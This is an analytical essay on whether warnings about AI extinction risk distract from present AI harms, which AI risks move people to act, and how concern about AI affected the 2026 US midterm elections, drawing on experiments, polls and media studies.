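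The warnings could still have taken time from present harms. Without them, the success of ChatGPT might have led the committee to spend 150 hours on AI anyway, with the same 80% for present harms, or 120 hours. In that case, the warnings would have reduced the time spent on present harms by 20 hours, even though that time rose from the year before. Most of the available evidence consists of shares or before-and-after comparisons, and this example shows why both can mislead.

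### Concern among individuals

An experiment can make the right comparison, between people who read the warnings and people who don't. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi reported three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose one afterwards to fit the results.

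Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone or political slant.

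All participants then rated statements about existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi came to think that this question mixed up likelihood and impact, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how great its impact would be. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

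The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. An effect of +0.28 means reading them raised the average rating by 0.28 points. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
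| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | under 0.005 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability of causing immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 | under 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | under 0.005 | 0.051 |
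| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The adjustment accounts for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, and even if all were false, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 0.05 threshold by chance.

People who read the headlines thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. If the distraction hypothesis were true of individuals, the same people should have become less concerned about immediate risks. Instead, concern rose in six of the seven results for risks such as bias and job loss, although only one of those six increases is clearly more than chance.

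The exception is the impact rating in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the significance threshold, but this doesn't prove there was no effect. The effect disappeared in the third, larger experiment. The 95% confidence interval there, calculated from the reported P value, is about −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 looks unlikely.

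However, the third experiment did not repeat the second exactly. It had no British participants, and people rated every statement about immediate risks, whereas those in the second rated one chosen at random. Either change might have affected the outcome. The drop was also the most striking of many results, which makes it more likely to be a fluke.

In the third experiment, people rated immediate risks well above existential ones for both capability and likelihood, but gave the two about the same score for impact. Rating a catastrophe for humanity no higher than biased software is odd, and suggests that a ten-point scale is a crude measure of how seriously people take a danger.

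These experiments cannot show what months of warnings do, because each person read five headlines once and answered straight away. Americans, including those in the control group, had also already had almost a year of news about extinction by February 2024. If that news had drawn their attention from present harms, it would have done so in all four groups, and comparing the groups would not reveal it.

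Participants could also give every danger a high rating, whereas legislators have limited time and must choose which dangers to address. Hoes and Gilardi did ask some participants to rank the risks and to sign a petition for responsible AI, which comes closer to a real choice, but their article reports only the ratings. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes described the result more cautiously than the title of her article with Gilardi does, saying that discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" happening at the expense of alertness to present problems.

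The article prompted one prominent critic, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, to say publicly that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had stopped believing it more than a year before. Narayanan, who co-writes the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, pointed out that the experiments tested individual opinions, and that distraction might also happen among the coalitions that lobby for policy, though he didn't think it had happened there either. He thought campaigners on AI safety and on AI ethics had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they were mostly unwilling to cooperate.

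### Searches, followers and the news

An AI governance researcher made the earliest attempt to test the claim with data on public discussion, in an informal analysis posted online in late 2023. The researcher, who stated that they were more worried about extreme risks than about current harms, compared Google searches before, during and after the spring of 2023, when the risk of extinction from AI was in the news. Searches for "algorithmic bias", "AI ethics" and "copyright" rose afterwards, as did searches for most of the critics and their organisations.

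The researcher then used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, allowing for general interest in AI. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much searches for a topic usually vary. The largest negative effect was on interest in copyright, at −0.3. The effect on interest in AI ethics was small, at −0.1. The effect was +0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League and +0.4 for the linguist Emily Bender, a co-author of the paper cited in the pause letter. The other ten effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

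This is weak evidence, as the researcher admitted. The model assumes that nothing else connects interest in extinction with interest in the other topics. If writers went on strike over AI in a month when extinction was out of the news, searches for copyright would rise while searches for extinction fell, and the coincidence would appear in the model as displacement. Searches for copyright did rise by 1.3 standard deviations after the spring, more than searches for any other topic.

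The researcher also counted Twitter followers. Critics who focus on present harms gained followers at least as fast while extinction was in the news as they had before, and Whittaker, Bender and Narayanan each had a sudden jump around that time. One likely reason is that journalists covering a warning of extinction want someone to dispute it. That helps the critics become better known, but an interview about why extinction is unlikely may leave little time to discuss present harms such as biased hiring software.

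Newspapers are a better measure of public discussion, and in most of them extinction was a minor subject. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to identify the negative effects of AI that each article reported, and found some in 16,312 articles. Of these, 50.6% covered harms to society, especially economic harms and political deception, 32.9% covered legal and rights problems such as privacy and discrimination, and only 7.24% covered existential risks.

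That figure probably understates coverage of long-term AI risk as a whole, because Allaham and colleagues counted instructions for making biological weapons under "content safety", along with abusive images and toxic speech. GPT-4o did the sorting, and when they checked it against 1,060 examples that two of them had labelled by hand, it had put 14.6% in a plainly wrong category. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because many were behind paywalls or had disappeared.

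Even so, if the press had been preoccupied with extinction, errors of this size could hardly have hidden it. An average over 34 months could hide a brief surge, though. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues, 2024) says that much of the mainstream English-language press amplified the story of AI catastrophe in 2023. Politicians may well react to a surge like that rather than to the average. The figures are also shares of coverage, so they cannot show whether newspapers would have published more about discrimination if nobody had mentioned extinction.

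An outlet's politics also affect which dangers its readers hear about. Right-leaning outlets gave existential risks slightly more coverage than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a companion study of six countries by the same three researchers, found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users of AI, while left-leaning ones wrote most about economic and environmental harm. Readers of either kind of outlet could miss some present harms for reasons unrelated to attention to extinction risk.

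### Money and legislative time

The 2023 analysis also covered grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two large funders of groups that work on present harms. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years, and in August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million for three, which is almost four times as much per year. Ford's grants to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, though they set no timetable.

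These grants show that funding did not stop at once. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of the decisions may date from before the spring, and the two foundations had already chosen to support this work. Displacement is more likely in a government that divides one AI budget among its departments, and the analysis did not cover any such government.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses for its report *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024) and concluded that the British government had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". The committee called fears of existential risk "exaggerated" and said that they "must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

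This warning only partly supports critics of the focus on existential risk. The committee wanted faster action on fraud, child abuse material, disinformation and discrimination, but it also wanted more computing power, more skilled workers and more help for university start-ups. Some of the attention it hoped to take from safety would therefore have gone to economic growth.

The committee also took seriously catastrophes short of extinction, which it defined as events that kill more than 1,000 people in the United Kingdom and cost tens of billions. It thought them unlikely within three years but impossible to rule out. Like many people who worry about long-term AI risk, it wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. It said relying on a few companies' promises "would be naïve".

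The closest it came to evidence that long-term risk takes attention from present harms was a complaint that ministers were too slow to give existing regulators the staff and powers to deal with AI. Officials may have been slow because they were busy with the risk of extinction, but governments often give regulators new work without paying for it.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument as a list of premises and examined each one. The argument as they reconstruct it is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

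- it increases hype and investment in AI;
- it lets technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves;
- it lets companies steer public discussion towards future risks;
- it leads politicians to write bills about AI systems that do not exist yet.

If it does all this, the argument runs, then it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives are prominent in the AI debate, but they were also prominent in debates over tobacco and energy, where they usually played the risks down. If companies were steering the discussion to avoid regulation, frightening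 the public about future AI would be a risky way to do it. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills against deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The point about investment is convincing. Newsom's veto proves less than they suggest, because California's legislature had already spent time on the bill, and the critics say that time is scarce. Their format also makes the critics' case look harder to prove than it is, since any one of the four effects could distract a government by itself.

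Swoboda and colleagues concede that attention to existential risk may distract somewhat from present harms. A developer who cares most about present harms might spend money removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. They rely on the informal analysis of 2023 for their claim that worry about existential risk may even increase attention to other harms. Risto Uuk, one of the seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter.

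Taking some attention from present harms would not in itself show that governments had the wrong priorities. The House of Lords committee thought that existential risk should not distract ministers largely because it thought the risk was exaggerated. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) goes further, calling the discussion of existential risk "speculative ideology" and pointing out that no AI had yet recursively improved itself. If that is right, any time officials spend on extinction is wasted. Someone who accepts Price's argument for taking unlikely disasters seriously could agree that this work takes a little time from present harms and still think it worthwhile. For this reason, the researcher behind the 2023 analysis decided that the argument over distraction was not very important and that people should argue about the size of the risks.

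### Harms that never reach the agenda

Long-term risk could displace present harms at international meetings without changing what ordinary people worry about. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers on large AI models and found 14 kinds of risk and harm, from discrimination and privacy violations to the exploitation of workers and natural resources. They argue that rich countries' most prominent initiatives, such as Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit and the G7's Hiroshima process, concentrated on technical safety and speculative catastrophes. They call the result a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the ones governments discuss.

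The British summit's programme fits this description, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk. Its organisers replied that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. By contrast, the American executive order of the previous month covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss as well as more extreme dangers.

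Domínguez Hernández and colleagues show that present harms were well documented, but they do not measure how much time governments gave to either kind of risk, or what officials would have discussed otherwise. Without the alarm of 2023, there might have been no AI summit. Their paper came out in June 2024, before Hoes and Gilardi published their results. Those results do not contradict it, because British survey participants can be as worried about biased software as ever while the officials who plan a summit leave it off the programme. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses both papers and still treats the effect on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

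People in poorer countries have the least say in such programmes. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (Gwagwa and Mollema, 2024) uses the philosopher Miranda Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice. People suffer this when society doesn't understand an important part of their experience because people like them have had little part in shaping its shared ideas. One of the paper's examples comes from African scholars, who warn that gendered chatbots could bring new expectations of women into African communities, much as colonial rule eroded the rights that women there had held. A regulator in Brussels or Washington who checks a chatbot for bias may not think to look for this.

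This problem would remain even if governments stopped talking about extinction, because officials from rich countries could spend a whole summit on present harms and discuss only those they recognise from home. Priorities can differ widely between regions, as news coverage shows. Of the regions in Allaham and colleagues' sample, Africa had the largest share of coverage about harms to society, 55.6%, and the smallest about existential risks. A summit with more seats for Africans would probably spend less time on extinction, but the seats would matter more than the change of subject. Gwagwa and Mollema want an agreement under the United Nations in which poorer countries help to decide what counts as a harm.

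### Displacement in the other direction

Some people who fear extinction argue that attention to present harms distracts from long-term risk. They say that halting the development of more powerful AI would also delay the job losses and abuses such systems could bring, but that a government could remove every bias from today's software without doing anything to prevent loss of control. They fear that money and talented people might go to fixing visible faults while companies build more dangerous systems with a clear conscience. Some also complain that American officials came to dislike the word "safety" because they associated it with campaigns against bias.

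Richards and colleagues say that making existential risk a priority may impair work on known harms, and that "the converse is not true". But their argument from limited attention applies in both directions. If a parliament can pass only a few AI laws in a year, a law on deepfakes might displace one on frontier models. The case for a halt is just as one-sided, because stopping future models does nothing for someone already rejected by today's hiring software.

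Data centres and job losses are the present concerns most likely to draw attention away from the risk of losing control of AI. A legislator whose constituents are angry about their electricity bills has to answer them, and her one technology adviser may have no time left for anything else. Once she has voted to limit data centres, she can also tell voters that she has acted on AI. But local opposition could help people who want to slow AI down, since companies need data centres to train larger models.

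Economic harms already appeared in about 25% of the news articles that Allaham and colleagues studied, compared with 7% for existential harms. This does not show that economic harms crowded out existential ones, just as a crowded summit programme does not prove the opposite. Loss of control might have had just as little coverage if nobody had been worried about jobs. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested this with the group that read about immediate dangers, but their article gives no figures for how those headlines changed concern about existential risk.

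Environmental harms appeared in fewer than 2% of the articles. The sample ends in October 2024, so it misses most of the local fights over data centres and all of the 2026 incidents that gave people a concrete reason to worry about loss of control. Environmental harms and loss of control have probably both gained attention since then, and that attention may have come from subjects other than AI.

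## Which AI risks move people to act

In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people think AI was more dangerous, but someone can worry about AI and do nothing about it. Signing a petition or joining a march takes time, and one more person rarely changes a government's decision, so even people who want AI regulated may leave the effort to others. Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, calls this difference between concern and participation a "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where projects ask for grants.

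### What people say they will do

Researchers can ask people whether they would act, offer them a real petition and see who signs, or count the people at a protest. Asking is cheapest, but it can greatly overstate how many will act. In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 and offered them three petitions about automation and AI. Almost 43% said they would sign one. The survey ended with a link to sign on Change.org, and about 3% of the sample signed, roughly one in fourteen of those who had said they would.

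What people say can also rank the options differently from what they do. Among participants who had read no political message, 17% chose a petition to protect workers from AI, 16% chose one to both protect workers and promote the technology, and 12% chose one only to promote it. Of the people who went on to sign, 52% signed the combined petition and 36% the protective one. The signing figures cover the whole sample, so the comparison is not exact, but a campaign that had relied on the stated choices would have backed the petition that fewer people signed.

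The same message can even increase support for political intervention while making people less willing to act themselves. Battiston and colleagues showed some participants a fictitious politician's statement that AI might help or harm the economy and that the government should both promote it and protect workers. These participants became 4 percentage points more likely to want politicians to intervene. But people who read this statement, or a wholly optimistic one, were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition. Perhaps people see less need to sign when a politician promises to deal with the problem.

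Climate campaigners have had the same problem. *Tell don't ask* (2026), by Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters, reports a field trial run with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on more than 350,000 Facebook users in three British cities. People had told the researchers that gentle, polite messages would motivate them, but urgent messages that told people what to do worked better in the trial. Shreedhar concluded in LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* that "asking nicely backfires". A test that asks people which message about AI would move them to act could be wrong in the same way.

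### Extinction in two message tests

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI risk on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four random messages and asked which were the most and least compelling as a reason to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from rating every message highly.

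Jobs ranked first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk came second from last in some groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract nevertheless puts it last "across all demographics", as does the summary in Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*.

Some message has to come last in a ranking like this, and its position doesn't show whether it would move 1% of people or 30%. Each theme also had only three messages, so one unpopular message could lower the theme's average a lot. Mental health scored poorly largely because of a message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was zero, neither liked nor disliked. Three different messages about extinction might have done better, although Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered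 more than its presentation.

The researchers' employers plan and promote campaigns. The Seismic Foundation works to raise public concern about AI, Blue State is a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations is a think tank in Brussels. The researchers take catastrophic risk seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want the extinction messages to fail, but they did have an interest in finding that a better-designed public campaign would work.

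They suggest three psychological barriers to explain the result:

- People avoid reminders of their own death and, when they cannot avoid them, cling more tightly to what they already believe. Psychologists call this terror management theory.
- People underestimate exponential growth, so a forecast in which AI systems speed up their own improvement sounds unrealistic.
- People engage more easily with information that relates to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

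Trippenbach and colleagues call their use of these ideas "inferential" because they took the ideas from research on other subjects and did not test them on AI. Their own evidence fits the third barrier best. Google searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The 2023 extinction statement caused only a small peak in searches about extinction and did little to raise interest in regulation. A boy's suicide also reminds people of death, and weapons of mass destruction could kill millions, yet both subjects attracted more interest than extinction did.

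*The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion in 1983, is a difficult case for the theory of Trippenbach and colleagues. They reply that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If they are right, it is hard to move people to act on the risk of extinction from AI because they have no familiar example, and a serious incident could supply one.

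Social Change Lab's 2026 trial came closer to a proper experiment. The lab registered its plan in advance, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms, and measured how willing they were to act. A technology founder who wants campaigners to lead with present harms summarised the results in an online essay. On the lab's mobilisation index, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

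The lab had proposed to measure both intentions and tangible actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, but the founder does not explain how it combined its measures into these scores. The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab set the strongest harm at 100 and scaled the others to it. If so, extinction's score of 14 does not mean that 14% of people would act.

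More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with 3% in Battiston and colleagues' survey. Part of the difference may be due to how much effort signing took. The founder gives only one figure for all participants, so it is unclear whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than people who had read about the environment.

Extinction came at the bottom in both tests, and because they used different methods in different countries, the result is hard to dismiss as an accident of wording. The tests give much weaker evidence about which risk belongs at the top, since the American one had no messages about the environment and the British one had no separate category for harm to children. Jobs came first in America but well behind the environment in Britain. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest this may be because people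 who cared a great deal about their jobs still tended to see retraining as their own responsibility and seldom connected the problem with politics.

Extinction scored low, but not all long-term AI risks did. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality or mental health, and they appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. A campaigner who wants tests for frontier models could therefore talk about weapons without mentioning extinction.

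It is also hard to tell from averages whether a cause can recruit a small number of committed people. In one of PauseAI UK's hopeful scenarios, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby politicians. That is about one British adult in 5,500, so a trial with 3,467 participants would quite likely include none of them. Warnings of extinction could recruit those volunteers even if they left nearly everyone else unmoved, but such warnings would then be a poor choice for a campaign that needs millions of voters.

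### An audience that chose to come

The most encouraging figures for extinction arguments come from an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case he and Eliezer Yudkowsky make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for another 35, before the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after.

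Soares and Kestin reported the results themselves in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. After the event, the average estimate of the risk if nobody impeded AI developers rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and before Soares began, 93% already agreed at least somewhat that the risk should be a global priority. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, about 40% agreed with the same statement. AI's considerable progress between the two surveys can hardly explain a gap of more than 50 points. A public campaign would also have to reach people who stayed at home because they thought the subject absurd or too depressing. Half of those who attended are missing from the before-and-after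 comparison, and there was no control group to show how much the answers would have changed without the talk.

The event does show that the argument can persuade newcomers who are willing to listen. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them. But the survey measured only beliefs. Nobody had to sign a petition, give money or come to a protest, so the newcomers who changed their minds may not have acted on their new views.

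### A march and a planning dispute

According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, the London march of February 2026 was the largest protest ever held solely about the risks of AI. Half of the roughly 300 marchers were Pull the Plug supporters, leaving about 150 from PauseAI. A year earlier, PauseAI's largest British protest had drawn fewer than 50 people.

PauseAI UK estimates, very roughly, that attendance doubles every seven months. At that rate, growing from 300 marchers to the million in its most ambitious scenario would take nearly seven years, although the group expects an AI disaster to bring people out sooner. According to Transformer, Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, gave another reason for the small numbers when she said that people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting".

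Opponents of data centres have found supporters more easily. The founder who summarised Social Change Lab's trial writes that more than 1,800 people in a small Pennsylvania town signed a petition against a proposed data centre, which was then abandoned. According to the same essay, there are more than 800 community groups in 49 American states, over twice as many as at the start of 2026. By its figures, local opposition delayed $156 billion of construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so these sums overstate what the campaigns have stopped.

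Signing a petition takes far less effort than marching through London, so the 1,800 signatures and 300 marchers are not a fair comparison. The 2023 pause letter gathered far more signatures, though from all over the world, and did not lead to a pause. The Pennsylvania figure is impressive because the town was small and the campaign succeeded.

The two campaigns also differ in what they ask for. Residents who oppose a data centre can usually go to a local board that has the power to refuse it and a set date for deciding. PauseAI wants an international agreement, which the British government could not deliver alone. Residents also complain about water, noise and electricity bills, and some of them might fight a warehouse or a power station just as hard. Their success is therefore only partly evidence of which AI risks move people, since it also reflects how winnable their demands are.

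In an essay for Waging Nonviolence (2025), written before most of the growth in data-centre groups, Social Change Lab described protests over AI as local and disconnected. The lab listed five ingredients of a successful movement and put grievance, or anger, first. Anger comes more easily to a resident who can blame a company for a higher bill than to someone who fears what a future system might do.

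### Legislators as the audience

People who campaign on extinction can reply that they do not need mass support. ControlAI takes its case directly to legislators, and its few advisers persuaded 125 British parliamentarians to sign its statement, at a rate of about eight a month. Prominent people who agree on little else have also accepted the argument. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) reports that hundreds of public figures, including Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, signed a petition that October.

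A briefing is more like the Harvard event than a message test, because the legislator hears the whole argument, can raise objections and gets answers. Legislators who agree to a meeting are also self-selected, but this matters less for lobbying than for polling, because a few sympathetic members of parliament can propose an amendment or secure a debate even if they aren't typical. The low scores for extinction in public surveys are therefore weak evidence against ControlAI's method.

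ControlAI's work has led to Lords debates and a private member's bill, but these have put no binding duty on any AI company. In August 2025, PauseAI UK published a letter from more than 60 British politicians accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The company had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without first giving the government's AI Security Institute access to it. Google did give the institute early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro. PauseAI UK cites the timing to suggest that the letter had an effect, but Google may have planned to give early access anyway.

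That December the group also helped bring about a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, where MPs can discuss a subject but cannot pass a law. It sent a memo to every MP and drafted some of the speeches. Its next proposals were much more modest than a global pause. One was an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let the AI Security Institute hear about attacks that use AI in new ways.

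Politicians can also have a mobilisation gap. Signing is easy for a member of parliament, just as promising to sign a petition is easy for a survey participant, and neither shows what the person will do when action requires a sacrifice. A better measure would be how many of the 125 who signed would vote for binding rules against the wishes of their party leaders.

This route partly overlaps with public campaigning. ControlAI credits messages from the public with part of its support. A few thousand letter-writers can be enough to get a legislator to accept a meeting, though they are far too few to swing a national election. A warning that moves only a small minority may therefore still help secure meetings.

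### From present harms to long-term risk

Campaigners could also recruit people who are worried about a present harm and hope that they later support action on long-term risk. PauseAI UK calls concerns such as job automation "a good stepping stone" towards facing the risk of extinction. Sterri and Skjelbred would rely on such concerns much more heavily, arguing that widespread job losses could turn labour movements against advanced AI and create enough pressure for an enforceable international ban on frontier research.

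Trippenbach and colleagues hope that laws passed for other reasons can reduce the risk of extinction without parents or workers having to start worrying about it. Anger over chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead a legislature to require safety tests before release and independent audits, protect whistleblowers, and establish liability for harm. Officials could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this with the way separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy supply merged into environmental policy.

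They are right to call this outcome "contingent". A legislature could respond to a teenager's death with age limits or parental controls, which might satisfy the people who campaigned but would do nothing about a model that helps people make weapons. A union that won compensation for workers displaced by AI would have achieved its purpose while developers kept building more capable systems.

The available experiments provide only weak evidence. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, reading a pessimistic statement about jobs made people 6.7 percentage points more likely to want politicians to intervene. But support for regulation, redistribution and education rose by similar amounts whether people had read the pessimistic statement or an optimistic one, so fear of job loss did not lead them to favour regulation in particular. Battiston and colleagues also cite an experiment by Anelli and colleagues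 (2025), who showed workers videos of AI models doing the main task of their own occupation. The videos affected support for automation taxes and AI regulation but not for ordinary redistribution. This is closer to the effect campaigners hope for, but a worker who wants to keep AI out of her office may have no view on whether laboratories should test new models for dangerous abilities.

None of these studies followed people who had joined a campaign about a present harm to see what they supported later. The joint march in London did not show whether Pull the Plug's supporters would back a halt to frontier development. The two sides may also disagree about the facts. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, told Transformer that they struggle to agree even on how much water data centres use.

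Researchers could look for better evidence in the fights over data centres. They could survey residents before a local campaign begins and again a year after it ends, and compare them with people in similar towns where no company had proposed to build. If support for safety rules for frontier models grew more among campaigners than among similar people in the other towns, the stepping-stone theory would have some direct support. Results from towns where the campaign won would be especially useful, because the original grievance would be gone.

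## How concern about AI turns into votes

Concern about AI can change an election only if voters give it enough weight against other issues to vote on it, and see a difference between the candidates. By the midterms of 3 November 2026, most American voters were worried about AI, but very few ranked it as their top issue. In the congressional primary where AI groups spent the most, the two leading candidates largely agreed about AI. In dozens of towns and counties, though, people could vote directly on data centres.

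### What voters believed

In October 2026, 62% of voters told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could get out of control and put humanity's future at risk, about the same as in August 2025 despite several alarming incidents in between. More voters, 84%, saw a threat to workers. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% think it is advancing too slowly.

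The Seismic Foundation, which helped to run the American message test, has reported a result that looks quite different, with concern about loss of control falling from 67% to 36%. If people had changed their minds, nearly half of those who used to worry would have stopped, and the Reuters/Ipsos figure should have dropped too.

The two results are compatible if the questions measured different things. Someone can agree that AI could get out of control but rarely think about it. Asked what concerns her about AI, she may name jobs or electricity bills instead, especially if they are among the choices. Concern about loss of control would then fall because other worries had grown, even though belief in the danger had not changed. A change in the wording or the sample between Seismic's two readings could also produce a fall that large. The steady Reuters/Ipsos figure is the better guide to whether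 people believe in the danger.

### How much it counted

Polls taken around the election put the share of voters influenced by AI as an issue anywhere from under 0.5% to 56%. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than one in 200 people named AI or data centres when a New York Times/Siena poll, published in October, asked for their most important issue in their own words. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked people what had driven their vote, and AI came last of the options, at 1%. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) describes the *Newsweek* discussion where Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, gave that result.

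The high figure comes from CNN's voter poll, which found that AI and data centres were "crucial" to the vote of 23% and a "major factor" for another 33%. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, give the same total of 56% and point out that more voters cited government corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They write for the Center for AI Safety, which would have had reason to leave out that comparison. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes a similar result from an exit poll of thousands of voters, in which data centres were a major factor for over half but not the most crucial issue.

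A voter can have several major factors but only one most important issue, so all of these figures can be right. Asking about major factors can overstate an issue's effect, because someone who dislikes data centres but voted Democratic over grocery prices may still call data centres a major factor. Asking for a single issue can understate the effect, because it misses a concern that ranks third for millions of people and decides the vote of those torn over the first two. Wiblin thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest driver of the vote. That is his own estimate, and he wants Congress to act on AI, but it fits the polls.

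If 1% of voters decide on AI alone, and they vote four to one for the candidate who wants stricter rules instead of splitting evenly, the margin between the candidates changes by 0.6 percentage points. In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" in an advertisement. Brown won by 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). AI could have accounted for part of that margin, but to account for all of it at the same four-to-one split, about 8% of voters would have had to decide on AI alone, many times more than the single-issue polls found.

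*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) uses an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults to examine whether opposition to data centres affected voting. Among those who opposed data centres in their communities, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. The link between opposition and voting plans remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. They conclude that the Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed" to the party's losses.

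Some people may also have turned against data centres because they had already turned against Donald Trump, who promoted them loudly all year. A single survey can't show which view led to the other. Opposition to data centres also often failed to change votes. In the CBS exit poll, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area, but most of them still voted for Republican candidates.

### Two races with AI in them

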